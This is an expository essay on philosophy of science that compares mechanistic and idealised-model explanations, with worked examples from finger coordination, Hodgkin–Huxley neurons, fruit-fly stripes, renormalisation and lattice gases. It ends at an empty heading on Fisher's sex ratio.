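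A law that mentions no parts can help to explain a particular event, but it can't explain the regularity it describes. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law helps to explain the pop because we can use it to work out how much less the balloon would have swelled if she had heated it less. At constant pressure, going from 20°C to 50°C adds about 10% to the volume. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only states the same fact more precisely. To answer, we need to mention the molecules, which move faster when the gas is heated and so hit the rubber harder.

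Siegel and Craver call a model a "phenomenal model" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not what is inside it. Such a model is no better as a constitutive explanation than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

A car contains an ashtray, but the ashtray is not part of the mechanism that moves the car. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, known as mutual manipulability, is to change the part and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then set the whole going and see whether the part changes. To test whether a brain region belongs to the mechanism of memory, for instance, a neuroscientist could stimulate the region and see whether this affects recall, then ask people to recall something and see whether the region becomes more active.

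Siegel and Craver explain why a single result of this kind can mislead. A region may show activity in a scan during recall only because it receives signals from the regions that produce recall. Removing a region may abolish recall because the surgery made a neighbouring region swell. Stimulating it may bring back a memory because the stimulation spread to a neighbouring region. Results in both directions rule out some of these mistakes, though an experimenter could still make two of them at once.

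According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the test is incoherent in principle. The difficulty comes from Woodward's idea of an intervention, which changes one variable and no other. The behaviour of a whole consists of the behaviour of its parts, so nobody can change the first without changing the second. For example, Ford and colleagues carried out half of the test on slime mould when they made cells gather by making a patch of them pulse. For the other half, one could starve the cells so that they gather, and then check that they pulse. But starvation acts on every cell directly, so the pulses would not show that gathering affects the cells.

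The objection is serious if the test is meant to define what a part is, and Siegel and Craver describe several rival definitions as still under discussion. It matters less to an experimenter who only wants evidence. If a region affects recall and recall engages the region, the experimenter has a decent reason to look there first.

An explanation can identify the right parts and still be wrong about how they work. Craver grades explanations from how-possibly, through how-plausibly, to how-actually. A how-plausibly explanation fits what scientists already know about the parts, and a how-actually explanation describes the parts and activities that in fact produce the phenomenon. Craver also distinguishes sketches, which have gaps, from more complete explanations. A sketch can be correct about what it covers even when a more detailed account is false. Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami's simulation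 of slime-mould centres, for example, is detailed but gives only a how-possibly explanation.

### The mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this way of thinking into a condition on models. They call it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It has two clauses:

- (a) The variables in the model correspond to things in the mechanism behind the phenomenon, which may be components, activities, properties or features of its organisation.
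- (b) Where the model makes one variable depend on another, the dependence corresponds to a causal relation among the mechanism's components.

The car-following model of traffic satisfies (a) because its variables are the speeds of cars and the gaps between them. It satisfies (b) because it makes a car's acceleration depend on the gap in front, and real drivers do speed up and slow down in response to that gap.

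It is less clear how much of a model has to correspond to the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes a separate paper in which Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to a part and at least one dependency to a causal relation. Siegel and Craver add that the requirement applies only to constitutive explanations, and that it separates models that give some information about the inside of a mechanism from those that give none. Although the requirement is fairly weak, Kaplan and Craver hold that one of the best-known models of human movement fails to meet it.

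### Two fingers

There are two easy ways to move both index fingers from side to side at the same time. They can mirror each other, both moving inwards and then both outwards, which is called in-phase movement. Or they can both go left and then both go right, like windscreen wipers, which is called anti-phase movement. If you start in anti-phase and speed up, at some point your fingers slip into the in-phase pattern, and they don't slip back when you slow down.

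Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and H. Bunz published a model of this switch in 1985. Its only variable is the relative phase p, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π, or half a cycle, for anti-phase. It changes at the rate:

dp/dt = −a sin p − 2b sin 2p

Here a and b are positive numbers, and the model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers speed up. When p is 0 or π, both sines are zero, so either pattern can continue for ever if nothing disturbs it. To find out what a small disturbance does, we can use the same stability analysis as for the traffic and the amoebae. Suppose p = π + u, where u is tiny. Then sin p is about −u and sin 2p is about 2u, which gives:

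du/dt ≈ (a − 4b) u

The disturbance dies away if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is smaller, so anti-phase movement loses its stability when b/a falls below 1/4. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5 the growth rate is −1, and the fingers return to anti-phase after a small slip. With b = 0.2 the rate is +0.2, and the slip grows until the fingers reach the in-phase pattern. Near p = 0, the same calculation gives du/dt ≈ −(a + 4b) u, which always shrinks the disturbance, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed. When the fingers slow down, anti-phase movement becomes stable again, but they don't switch back because the in-phase pattern is still stable.

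The model also predicts that, just before the switch, the fingers will recover from disturbances more and more slowly and their relative phase will wander, because a − 4b approaches zero as b/a falls towards 1/4. Experiments by Kelso and colleagues in the 1980s found both effects.

Kaplan and Craver argue that the model nevertheless redescribes the switch instead of explaining it. The variable p is a relation between two fingers, and a and b don't stand for any muscle, nerve or brain region. Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the two sine terms as a simple way to get two stable patterns at low speeds and one at high speeds. Deriving the switch from the equation is a bit like deriving the expansion of gases from the gas law. The philosopher Gervais calls this the "mere description" worry.

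Some defenders of the model reply that prediction is enough for explanation. As Ross reports, Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero held that a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. But a barometer predicts storms without explaining them. Ross, who also wants to defend models of this general kind, thinks their reliance on predictive success left them open to the objection.

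But the model explains more than a barometer does, because speeding up the fingers causes the switch. By Siegel and Craver's own standards, it can support a causal-history explanation of why a particular person's fingers switched when they did. It doesn't, however, explain why moving faster weakens anti-phase coordination. The fall in b/a is an assumption of the model, and explaining it requires studying the nervous system and the muscles. Kelso and colleagues later published work relating finger movements to recorded brain activity, so they don't seem to have considered the equation for p a complete explanation. Kaplan and Craver are right about the constitutive question, but "redescribes" is too weak a word for a model that correctly predicted how the fingers would behave just before they switched.

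### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

It is harder to decide about equations that do refer to things inside the system. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the nerve impulse, a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. They based it on measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

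V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each is a conductance (how easily the membrane lets the ions through) multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would stop. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change with the voltage, at rates that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements.

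When a stimulus raises the voltage, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and produces the upstroke of the impulse. More slowly, h falls, which shuts off the sodium flow, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. Because n appears to the fourth power, doubling it from 0.5 to 1 makes the potassium conductance sixteen times as large.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers in their equations, such as n⁴, because they fitted the curves. n⁴ can be read as the chance that four independent gates are all open. Hodgkin and Huxley had a similar picture in mind, but they warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for it.

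According to Brigandt, in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and the Limits of Philosophical Accounts of Mechanistic Explanation*, Craver holds that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations merely represented the nerve impulse, and that the explanation came with later research on ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane. On this view, Hodgkin and Huxley described very exactly how the membrane's conductances change without knowing what changes them.

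Arnon Levy disagreed in 2014, arguing that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular details on purpose and that their equations explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events in its membrane. We explain the pressure of a gas in a similar way, by adding up the collisions of its molecules without needing to know what the molecules are made of.

The mapping requirement seems to favour Levy. Sodium and potassium currents are real and do change the voltage, so the equations easily meet Kaplan's "at least one" standard. They can also be used to answer what-if questions about the impulse. For example, they show that it would be smaller if there were less sodium outside the cell. Craver is right that the equations don't explain why the membrane lets in more sodium when the voltage rises. But that is a different question, and it is hard to see why leaving it open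 should stop them from explaining the impulse. Research on ion channels also leaves things unexplained, such as why the atoms in the channel protein bond as they do. Requiring an explanation to explain all its own ingredients would rule out every explanation outside fundamental physics.

### Different parts, same behaviour

So far, each explanandum has been the behaviour of one kind of system. Some objections to the mapping requirement come from scientists who want to know why systems with different parts behave alike. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, takes an example from the neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger, who proposed that brains repeat a few standard computations in different places. One of these is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a pool of surrounding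 neurons.

For instance, if a neuron's input is 10, the total for the pool is 90 and the constant is 10, the response is 10/100, or 0.10. If a brighter scene doubles all the inputs, the response becomes 20/190, or about 0.105. The response therefore still depends on the pattern in the scene but changes little with brightness. Different brain areas and animals seem to carry out this division with different cellular machinery, so Chirimuuta concludes that examining the machinery explains little about why the computation is so common. A better explanation is that the computation lets neurons transmit information efficiently. Chirimuuta calls this an efficient coding explanation and compares it to explanations of biological traits as optimal.

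Mechanists have two fairly good replies. If efficient coding explains why brains came to have this computation, it looks like a causal-history explanation through evolution or learning, which mechanists accept. And if a model correctly describes a neuron as dividing its input by the activity of its neighbours, it partly describes how the mechanism is organised. Siegel and Craver make this second point about a model of memory that leaves out most neural detail. They count the model as a constitutive explanation, though an incomplete one, provided that it captures the real mechanism's organisation. Chirimuuta can still object that the reasons for calling a code efficient are mathematical and would hold for any device with the same job. That seems true, but it doesn't by itself explain why brains have an efficient code rather than a wasteful one.

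Ross's example is harder to fit into the mechanist view. In 1948 Hodgkin injected steady currents into single nerve cells from crabs and found three kinds of response. Class I neurons fire slowly when the current is weak and smoothly speed up as it increases. Class II neurons stay silent until the current is fairly strong, then fire at a substantial rate that changes little as the current increases further. Class III neurons don't keep firing.

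Researchers have since found class I behaviour in rat and crustacean neurons and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their parts. There are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel. Ross asks why such different cells fire in the same way.

Neuroscientists begin by simplifying the equations for each kind of neuron. Some variables change much faster than others, so one can pretend that the fast ones reach their final values instantly. The simplified models of class I neurons all go from rest to firing through the same type of bifurcation, which is a qualitative change in behaviour as some quantity crosses a threshold. (The loss of anti-phase movement at b/a = 1/4 is also a bifurcation.) In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that models with this particular bifurcation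 can all be converted into one equation, called the canonical model:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and each trip around the circle is one spike. The number r represents the input current, measured from the threshold. At θ = 0, the equation reduces to dθ/dt = 2r. If r is negative, θ can't get past this point and the neuron stays at rest. If r is slightly positive, θ moves past it slowly and then quickly around the rest of the circle, so the neuron fires with long gaps between spikes. A full trip takes π/√r units of time, which is about 31 units when r = 0.01 and 16 when r = 0.04. The firing rate therefore rises smoothly from zero at the threshold, which is the class I pattern.

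Ross argues that this model explains the shared behaviour but fails the mapping requirement. The input r comes from outside the neuron, and θ describes the state of the whole cell, not of any part. Adding details about the channels would make the explanation worse, since a model that includes a rat neuron's channels no longer covers the crab. Ross accepts that the canonical equation alone might only describe how class I neurons fire. The explanation is the equation together with the steps that derive it from each detailed model, because those steps show that the differences between the cells don't matter. Ross classes this as a minimal model explanation, in Batterman and Rice's sense.

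In a passage that Ross quotes, Kaplan and Craver call it "merely suggestive" that other systems show a similar pattern, and hold that this does nothing to explain the original phenomenon. This objection assumes that the phenomenon to be explained is the behaviour of one system. Ross wants to explain why different neurons behave similarly, and a separate account of each neuron's channels would not explain that.

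However, the canonical model depends on mechanisms more than Ross's argument suggests. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem applies to any model with the right bifurcation, but it doesn't explain why so many neurons have that bifurcation. Answering that question, or finding out whether a newly discovered neuron belongs to the class, requires studying the neurons themselves. The canonical model is also derived by simplifying detailed models, many of them relatives of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, whose variables correspond to real currents. These detailed models connect the canonical model to the parts of the cell, even though its own variables don't correspond to any parts.

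### Is more detail always better?

Ross's remark about the rat and the crab points to a more general charge that mechanists must think adding detail always improves a model. Kaplan gave some basis for this charge in 2011, when he wrote that adding mechanistically relevant details, such as variables for more components, improves an explanation. Modellers often find the opposite. Ross quotes the neuroscientists John Rinzel and Bard Ermentrout, who warned that too much detail can hide the critical elements of a system, although they also valued detailed models for comparison with experiments.

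Craver and Kaplan answered the charge in 2020 by denying that a model has to describe everything about a mechanism, or that every extra detail improves it. They argued that only relevant details count, and that relevance depends on the contrast between what happened and a specific alternative. For example, if we ask why a neuron fired rather than staying silent, it is relevant that enough sodium channels opened, but it may not matter which of the hundred-odd types of potassium channel the cell has. If we ask why the spike lasted two milliseconds rather than one, the type of potassium channel may matter a great deal.

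This answer rebuts the crude version of the charge and moves Craver and Kaplan closer to Ross. If the contrast is between class I and class II firing across many species, then the details that differ between species are irrelevant by Craver and Kaplan's own rule, and a model loses nothing by omitting them. But to accept this, they have to treat a shared pattern as something worth explaining, which they seemed unwilling to do in 2011.

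Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, also defend mechanistic explanation, but they think the answer needs changes. One difficulty, which they call the Odd Ontology Problem, concerns what sort of thing a contrast is. A neuron produces a spike, and it is odd to think of it as producing a spike-rather-than-silence. Another is the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem: if each contrast needs its own mechanism, a single neuron contains as many mechanisms as there are alternatives to compare the spike with. A third problem is what it means for an explanation to be complete if, as Craver believes, explanations are facts in the world.

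Kohár and Krickel modify the view to avoid these problems, but they see two remaining challenges and offer answers to both. Mechanists have to say how to determine which details are relevant to a contrast, and they have to answer a "vertical" version of the original charge. If opening a sodium channel is relevant to a spike, then the movement of the channel's atoms is presumably relevant too, since the channel would not have opened without it, and so on down to fundamental physics. Restricting explanations to relevant details doesn't obviously stop this descent. Siegel and Craver list the right level at which to stop as an open question, so they don't think contrasts have settled it either.

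### Mechanistic explanations idealise too

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that mechanistic explanations at least describe their parts accurately. Love and Nathan (2015), in *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation*, argue that biologists routinely and deliberately misrepresent how the parts of a mechanism affect one another. In the textbook account of the nerve impulse, for example, the sodium channels open, and then the potassium channels open while the sodium channels close. This account treats thousands of channels as a single reliable one, although each channel opens and shuts at random and the voltage only changes its chance of being open.

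Love and Nathan think this conflicts with mechanists' stated reason for preferring mechanistic explanations, which is that such explanations accurately represent the factors that make a difference. They conclude that biologists don't use mechanistic explanations in isolation, and that their practice has something in common with the model-building of population biologists.

Kaplan and Craver can accept some of this, because their requirement allows idealisation. The textbook could replace its single gate with thousands of flickering ones, and the explanation would become longer and more accurate without changing much. But since a mechanistic explanation can contain false statements, identifying one requires looking at what those statements are for. In the textbook they save effort, while in Ross's example we learn from the simplifying steps which details don't matter.

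### 136 equations for a fruit fly's stripes

A model can also map onto parts in great detail and still leave people puzzled. In 2000, George von Dassow and colleagues published such a model of the genes that maintain the boundaries between segments in a fruit-fly embryo. These genes are active in stripes that repeat every four cells. A gene called *wingless* is active in the second cell of each group of four, and a gene called *engrailed* in the third. The model covers five genes and their products, with 136 equations for each group of four cells and about fifty parameters, such as rates of decay, that nobody had measured.

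Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the slime-mould model, discussed the fly model in *Making Sense of Life*. In a review for The New York Review of Books, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reported that the investigators looked for a realistic set of parameter values that would reproduce the fly's pattern and found none. He also quoted Keller's complaint that, even if the model had worked, it would have been "cumbersome, messy, and, by itself effectively opaque to any kind of intuition".

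Lewontin reported that the original version failed, but not that von Dassow and colleagues worked out what was wrong with it. In that version, only Wingless, the protein made from *wingless*, switches on *engrailed*, and it leaks out of cell 2 equally on both sides. Chaves, Sontag and Sengupta (2007), in *Shape, size and robustness*, later used a simplified version, in which each gene is either on or off, to prove that no parameter values could have worked. Cells 1 and 3 receive the same amount of Wingless, so for *engrailed* to be on in cell 3 and off in cell 1, its threshold would have to be both below and above that amount.

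Von Dassow and colleagues then added two links to the network. In one, *wingless* helps keep itself active. In the other, a fragment of the protein Cubitus interruptus represses *engrailed*, which can keep it off in cell 1. They tried 240,000 random sets of parameter values, and 1,192 of them, about 1 in 200, produced the right pattern. This is a high success rate for a search over 48 parameters. If each parameter had worked over only a tenth of its range, they would have expected one success in 10⁴⁸ tries.

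Their result makes the model more impressive, but it doesn't answer Keller's complaint, because it doesn't explain why as many as 1 in 200 random sets work. Ingolia (2004), in *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*, found much of the answer by looking at one cell at a time. Both added links create positive feedback. Wingless keeps its own gene active, while *engrailed* and *cubitus interruptus* suppress each other, so whichever is ahead stays ahead. A cell therefore stays in whichever state it is put in. The three possible states (*wingless* on, *engrailed* on or neither on) match the stripes. The embryo starts with a rough pattern, which the cells only have to maintain.

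Feedback of this kind gives a cell a memory only if certain inequalities hold. For example, a cell that makes Wingless must contain enough of it to keep the gene active, and its neighbours must contain too little to switch theirs on. Ingolia derived four such conditions and tested them on 25,000 random sets of parameter values. Only 0.61% of the sets produced the pattern, but more than 90% of those met the conditions. Of the sets that met the conditions, 6.8% produced the pattern, more than ten times the overall rate. The memory is therefore nearly necessary for the pattern but far from sufficient. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the starting pattern lacked some of the regulators that the final pattern contains, and more realistic starting conditions removed many of these failures.

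Nobody can follow 136 equations in their head, although almost anyone can follow Ingolia's explanation. This is a problem for the view, which Brigandt finds in Bechtel and Abrahamsen, that we understand a mechanism by mentally simulating how its parts interact. Brigandt concludes that mathematical models can be an indispensable part of mechanistic explanations in biology. Craver can avoid the problem in a different way, because on the ontic view the explanation is in the embryo, whether or not anyone can grasp it intuitively. But biologists want to understand the embryo as well as list its interactions correctly, and the mapping requirement doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

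A feedback loop is part of how a mechanism is organised, so Ingolia's insight is about the mechanism, even though it took some simplification to find it. The result therefore doesn't show that mechanists were wrong to look to mechanisms for explanations.

The fly model is also incomplete, so it can't show that a complete mechanism would be equally opaque. One of the two added links had good experimental support, but the evidence for the other was only suggestive. The success rate of 1 in 200 overstates the network's robustness, because the network is particularly vulnerable to parameter changes in certain directions, according to the published version of *Shape, Size, and Robustness*. Ingolia also found that the model could not reproduce what happens when cells divide. In a real embryo, division doubles the width of the *wingless* and *engrailed* stripes, and signals between cells then narrow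 them again. Ingolia replaced some of the model's links with ones based on newer experiments, including the gene *sloppy-paired*, which took over the role of *cubitus interruptus* in the *engrailed* feedback loop. The stripes then narrowed as they do in the embryo.

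## How an idealised model can explain

Ingolia made the fly's stripes easier to understand by simplifying a detailed model. Many scientists go further and explain things with models that never had much detail and that they know to be false. In 2012 the philosopher Julian Reiss argued that this practice leads to a paradox. As Bokulich reports, Reiss picked out three claims about economics that many people accept, although they can't all be true:

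1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain things.
3. Only true accounts explain things.

Reiss thought that every proposed solution fails, so the paradox will probably remain. The same claims conflict in other sciences. In the car-following model, all drivers have identical reflexes, and Keller and Segel's model represents separate amoebae as a smooth density.

Rice (2018) argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that if idealised models were only calculating devices and explained nothing, much of what contemporary scientists claim to have explained would remain unexplained. Many mechanistic explanations would also be threatened, since they contain falsehoods too. Most philosophers who have taken up the puzzle therefore accept that idealised models can explain, and question one of the other two claims.

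### Harmless falsehoods

Michael Strevens agrees that only truths explain, but denies that the explanatory part of a model is false. He divides an idealised model into two parts. One part correctly describes the difference-makers, the causal factors without which the phenomenon would not have followed. The other part is false, and modellers include it to point out factors that make no difference.

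By Boyle's law, for example, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, because molecules in half the space hit the walls twice as often. Physicists often derive this by assuming that the molecules never hit one another. Molecules do collide, but when two identical ones collide head-on they swap velocities, so the effect on the walls is the same as if they had passed through each other. The assumption is false, but it conveys the true point that collisions between molecules make no difference to the pressure of a thin gas.

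An assumption that is harmless in explaining one phenomenon can ruin the explanation of another. Air molecules travel at roughly 500 metres per second at room temperature. If they never collided, the smell of burnt toast would cross a five-metre kitchen in about a hundredth of a second. A model that leaves out collisions therefore cannot explain why the smell takes longer.

Philosophers have proposed ways to check whether an idealisation is harmless. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober count it as harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the prediction. Ernan McMullin wanted modellers to correct their idealisations and justify each correction theoretically, because otherwise they could keep adjusting a bad model until it fitted the data.

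Elgin and Sober also treat a model's idealisations as harmless if the value it calculates is close to the real one. For example, crows crack walnuts by dropping them from about three metres up on average, and biologists explain such habits with models that calculate the best compromise between cracking the shell and saving effort. These models assume an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually. This shortcut is riskier than correcting the idealisations, because two false assumptions can cancel out and leave the right number.

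### Right answers from a wrong picture

Bokulich thinks that false accounts can explain, and that Newton's fictional force, for example, explains the tides. To explain its target, a model has to correctly answer a wide range of what-if questions about it. Bokulich also requires a "justificatory step", which specifies where the model applies and how far scientists can trust it.

Light rays meet these conditions. According to wave optics, rays do not exist, but they explain why a building casts a sharp shadow and how the shadow would move if the sun were lower. Wave optics supplies the justificatory step, because waves bend very little around objects much larger than their wavelength, and the wavelength of visible light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre. A ray model of sound would fail for the same building, because a low voice produces waves more than a metre long, which bend around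 the corner.

Bokulich's more surprising example comes from atoms in strong magnetic fields. Their spectra contain puzzling peaks, and each peak corresponds to a closed orbit that an electron would follow under classical physics. The physicists who studied the peaks knew that electrons have no definite orbits according to quantum mechanics, but they still used the classical orbits to explain the peaks.

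The philosopher Gordon Belot objects that such explanations only use some mathematics from the older theory, and that someone who had never heard of rays or orbits could prove the same results. Batterman replies that physicists need the physical picture to set up the calculation. To explain a rainbow, for example, they have to know the shape of the raindrops and how the drops bend light. This reply isn't very convincing, since raindrops also have a shape in wave optics. Bokulich has a better reply. She argues that explanations should advance understanding, and that the orbits give physicists an insight into the spectrum that the quantum calculation alone doesn't.

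Still, Bokulich's view requires quite a lot to be true. The model has to give correct answers to what-if questions, and the account of where it can be trusted has to be correct too. Someone who agrees with Strevens could say that these are the true part of the model and that the orbits are only a way of presenting it.

### Distortions that run through the whole model

Rice agrees with Bokulich that a model can explain while misdescribing the factors that make a difference. But Rice thinks a model often can't be separated into a true part that explains and a false part that doesn't, because the mathematics requires the false assumptions.

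One of Rice's examples is the thermodynamic limit, in which physicists treat a system as having infinitely many particles. They use it to explain phase transitions, such as boiling and the loss of magnetism in hot iron. In the standard mathematical treatment, a phase transition is a sudden jump or kink in some quantity, and a system with finitely many particles never has one. Rice concludes that the infinite limit distorts the process that produces the transition, and that physicists can't do without it.

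A toy magnet makes it easier to judge this argument. Suppose its N atoms are locked together, so that they all point up or all point down. Let x be the strength of the outside field acting on each atom, relative to the temperature. The average magnetisation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is then:

m = tanh(Nx)

With 10 atoms, m rises gently from −0.76 to 0.76 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With 10²⁰ atoms, the same rise occurs between x = −10⁻²⁰ and x = 10⁻²⁰. Only an infinite magnet has a true jump, but no instrument could distinguish that jump from the slope with 10²⁰ atoms. Strevens could therefore treat infinity as a harmless approximation to "very many". Rice is right that the mathematical definition requires infinity, but it doesn't follow that real boiling requires it.

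Rice also discusses a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. Diving is most profitable when the current is slack, in the middle of their foraging cycle, yet eiders often dive most at the beginning and end. In 2010 Heath and colleagues divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step, a model duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice. The model tracked the duck's stomach contents and energy stores, and the researchers calculated which sequence of choices would gain the most energy. That sequence matched the behaviour of real ducks better than models that considered only the time available or only the profitability of diving. Heath and colleagues explained the timing as a trade-off between the energy gained from dives, the limits of digestion and the tides.

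To turn this into an explanation by natural selection, biologists typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents, and constant selection pressures. Rice argues that these assumptions distort selection itself, the supposed difference-maker. But the part of the model that explains the timing seems fairly easy to separate out. Heath and colleagues based the currents and energy costs on observations, and the prediction got worse when they left out some of these constraints. The evolutionary assumptions matter more for explaining how ducks came to forage efficiently.

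If we can't separate out the distortions, we need another reason to trust the model. Rice finds one in universality, where systems with different small-scale make-ups show the same large-scale behaviour.

### What a minimal model explanation has to answer

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, developed this idea. They hold that some models explain because there is a demonstration that the details on which systems differ are irrelevant to their shared behaviour. The model may share a few features with the real systems, but Batterman and Rice deny that it explains because of this likeness. A complete explanation has to answer these questions:

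1. Why are the shared features necessary for the phenomenon?
2. Why are the remaining details irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Batterman and Rice reject what they call "common features" accounts, on which a model explains because it accurately represents what matters in its target. Examples include Strevens's view and the mapping requirement.

### Coins, dice and the bell curve

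Coins and dice give a simple example of irrelevant detail. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a single coin flip has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.5. A single die throw has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.71. The two distributions look very different, since a coin has two equally likely results and a die has six.

The total number of heads in 100 flips has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, because the spread of a sum grows with the square root of the number of things added. The total of 100 die throws has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of about 17.1. We can compare the two totals by subtracting the mean from each and dividing by its standard deviation. A total of 55 heads becomes 1, and a dice total of 367 becomes almost exactly 1. The table gives the chance that a total falls within one standard deviation of its mean.

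| Number added | Coins | Dice | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 72.9% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% | 68.2% | 68.3% |

We can also work out why the difference fades. One measure of a distribution's shape is the average fourth power of its rescaled values, which is 3 for the bell curve. A rescaled coin flip is always 1 or −1, so its fourth power averages 1, which is 2 below the bell curve's value. For a die the average is about 1.73, which is 1.27 below.

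The total of two flips can be −2, 0 or 2, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Dividing by √2 brings the standard deviation back to 1. The fourth powers are then 4, 0 and 4, and their average is 2, so the shortfall has halved from 2 to 1. The shortfall for the dice also halves, and both halve again each time we repeat the procedure. After ten rounds, each total contains 1,024 flips or throws, and the shortfalls are about 0.002 for the flips and 0.001 for the dice.

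The bell curve stays the same under this procedure, because if two independent quantities both follow it, their rescaled sum does too. Mathematicians call such a curve a fixed point of the procedure. The distributions for coins and dice both approach this fixed point, and the number of faces has less effect with each repetition.

Some details do matter. If someone glued 100 coins together, all facing the same way, every toss would give either 0 or 100 heads. NECSI, an American complex-systems institute, notes in an account of universality that batches of results approach the bell curve only if the results are sufficiently independent. Other systems converge on different curves, such as the Tracy–Widom distribution, which Quanta Magazine calls the bell curve's "complex cousin".

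### Renormalisation

Physicists use a similar procedure, called renormalisation, on systems whose parts interact. They developed it partly to explain why very different materials behave alike near their critical temperatures. Above a fluid's critical temperature, liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Just below it, the difference between their densities is proportional to a power of how far the temperature is below the critical value. The power is about 0.33 for substances as different as neon and methane. Some magnets lose their magnetisation with the same power as they approach their own critical temperature.

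In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Leo Kadanoff's block-spin method groups the spins into blocks. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a version with four spins in each block. A single spin replaces each block, pointing the way most of the four do, or up or down at random if they tie. One then shrinks the new lattice until its spacing matches the old lattice's, and repeats the procedure.

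Renormalisation makes some differences between systems grow and others shrink. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the spins are independent and each points up with probability p. The probability that a block points up is then:

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.6, the first round raises it to 0.648, and five rounds raise it to 0.97. A slight lean towards "up" therefore becomes overwhelming, and physicists call a quantity that grows in this way relevant. Many other details, such as whether each spin also interacts weakly with some that are further away, shrink as the difference between coins and dice did. Physicists call these irrelevant.

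At the critical temperature, the lattice has patches of aligned spins of all sizes, so blocking and shrinking it leaves the overall pattern much the same. Systems that approach the same fixed point under repeated renormalisation form a universality class. Neon, methane and the magnets belong to the same class.

An infinite lattice allows infinitely many rounds, which is another reason Rice regards the thermodynamic limit as essential. A lattice of 10²³ spins would shrink to a single block after about 38 rounds. That is normally enough to make the irrelevant details too small to measure, so here too infinity looks like a convenient substitute for a very large number.

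### A fluid with six directions

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas, a caricature of a fluid. Identical particles sit on a flat grid in which each point has six neighbours, and they all move one step at each tick of the clock. When particles meet and their momentum adds up to zero, they turn through 60 degrees. No real fluid looks like this, but with thousands of particles and some averaging, the lattice gas reproduces many features of real flow. In a pipe, for example, it flows fastest in the middle and its speed falls along a parabola towards the walls, as in smoothly flowing water.

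Real fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which include density, pressure and viscosity but not molecules. In *Lattice Gas Hydrodynamics in Two and Three Dimensions* (1987), Frisch, d'Humières and colleagues derived these equations from the rules of the lattice gas by averaging over large distances and long times, for flows much slower than the particles. They attribute this agreement to small-scale conservation laws and symmetries, which they say entirely determine the form of the large-scale equations.

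Batterman and Rice list similar features. Each particle is affected only by nearby particles (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry). Batterman and Rice use renormalisation to argue that everything else about the particles is irrelevant to the form of the flow.

Some details do matter, such as the shape of the grid. An earlier lattice gas used a square grid and failed to reproduce ordinary fluid flow because of a term for the momentum that the moving fluid carries with it. To calculate this term, one takes the cosine of the angle between the flow and each grid direction, raises it to the fourth power, and adds up the results. On a square grid the sum is 2 when the fluid flows along a grid line and 1 when it flows diagonally, so the fluid would behave differently in different directions. With six grid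 directions the sum is 2.25 at every angle.

The collision rules matter too. If particles on the six-way grid collide only in head-on pairs, each collision removes one particle from each of two opposite directions, so the difference between the numbers moving in those directions never changes. Real fluids don't conserve this difference, and conserving it spoils the model's large-scale behaviour. Frisch and colleagues describe how adding three-particle collisions solves this problem.

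Even in a well-designed lattice gas, the microscopic details affect the viscosity. Universality applies to the form of the equations, so explaining why honey is thicker than water requires studying the molecules.

### Fisher's sex ratio

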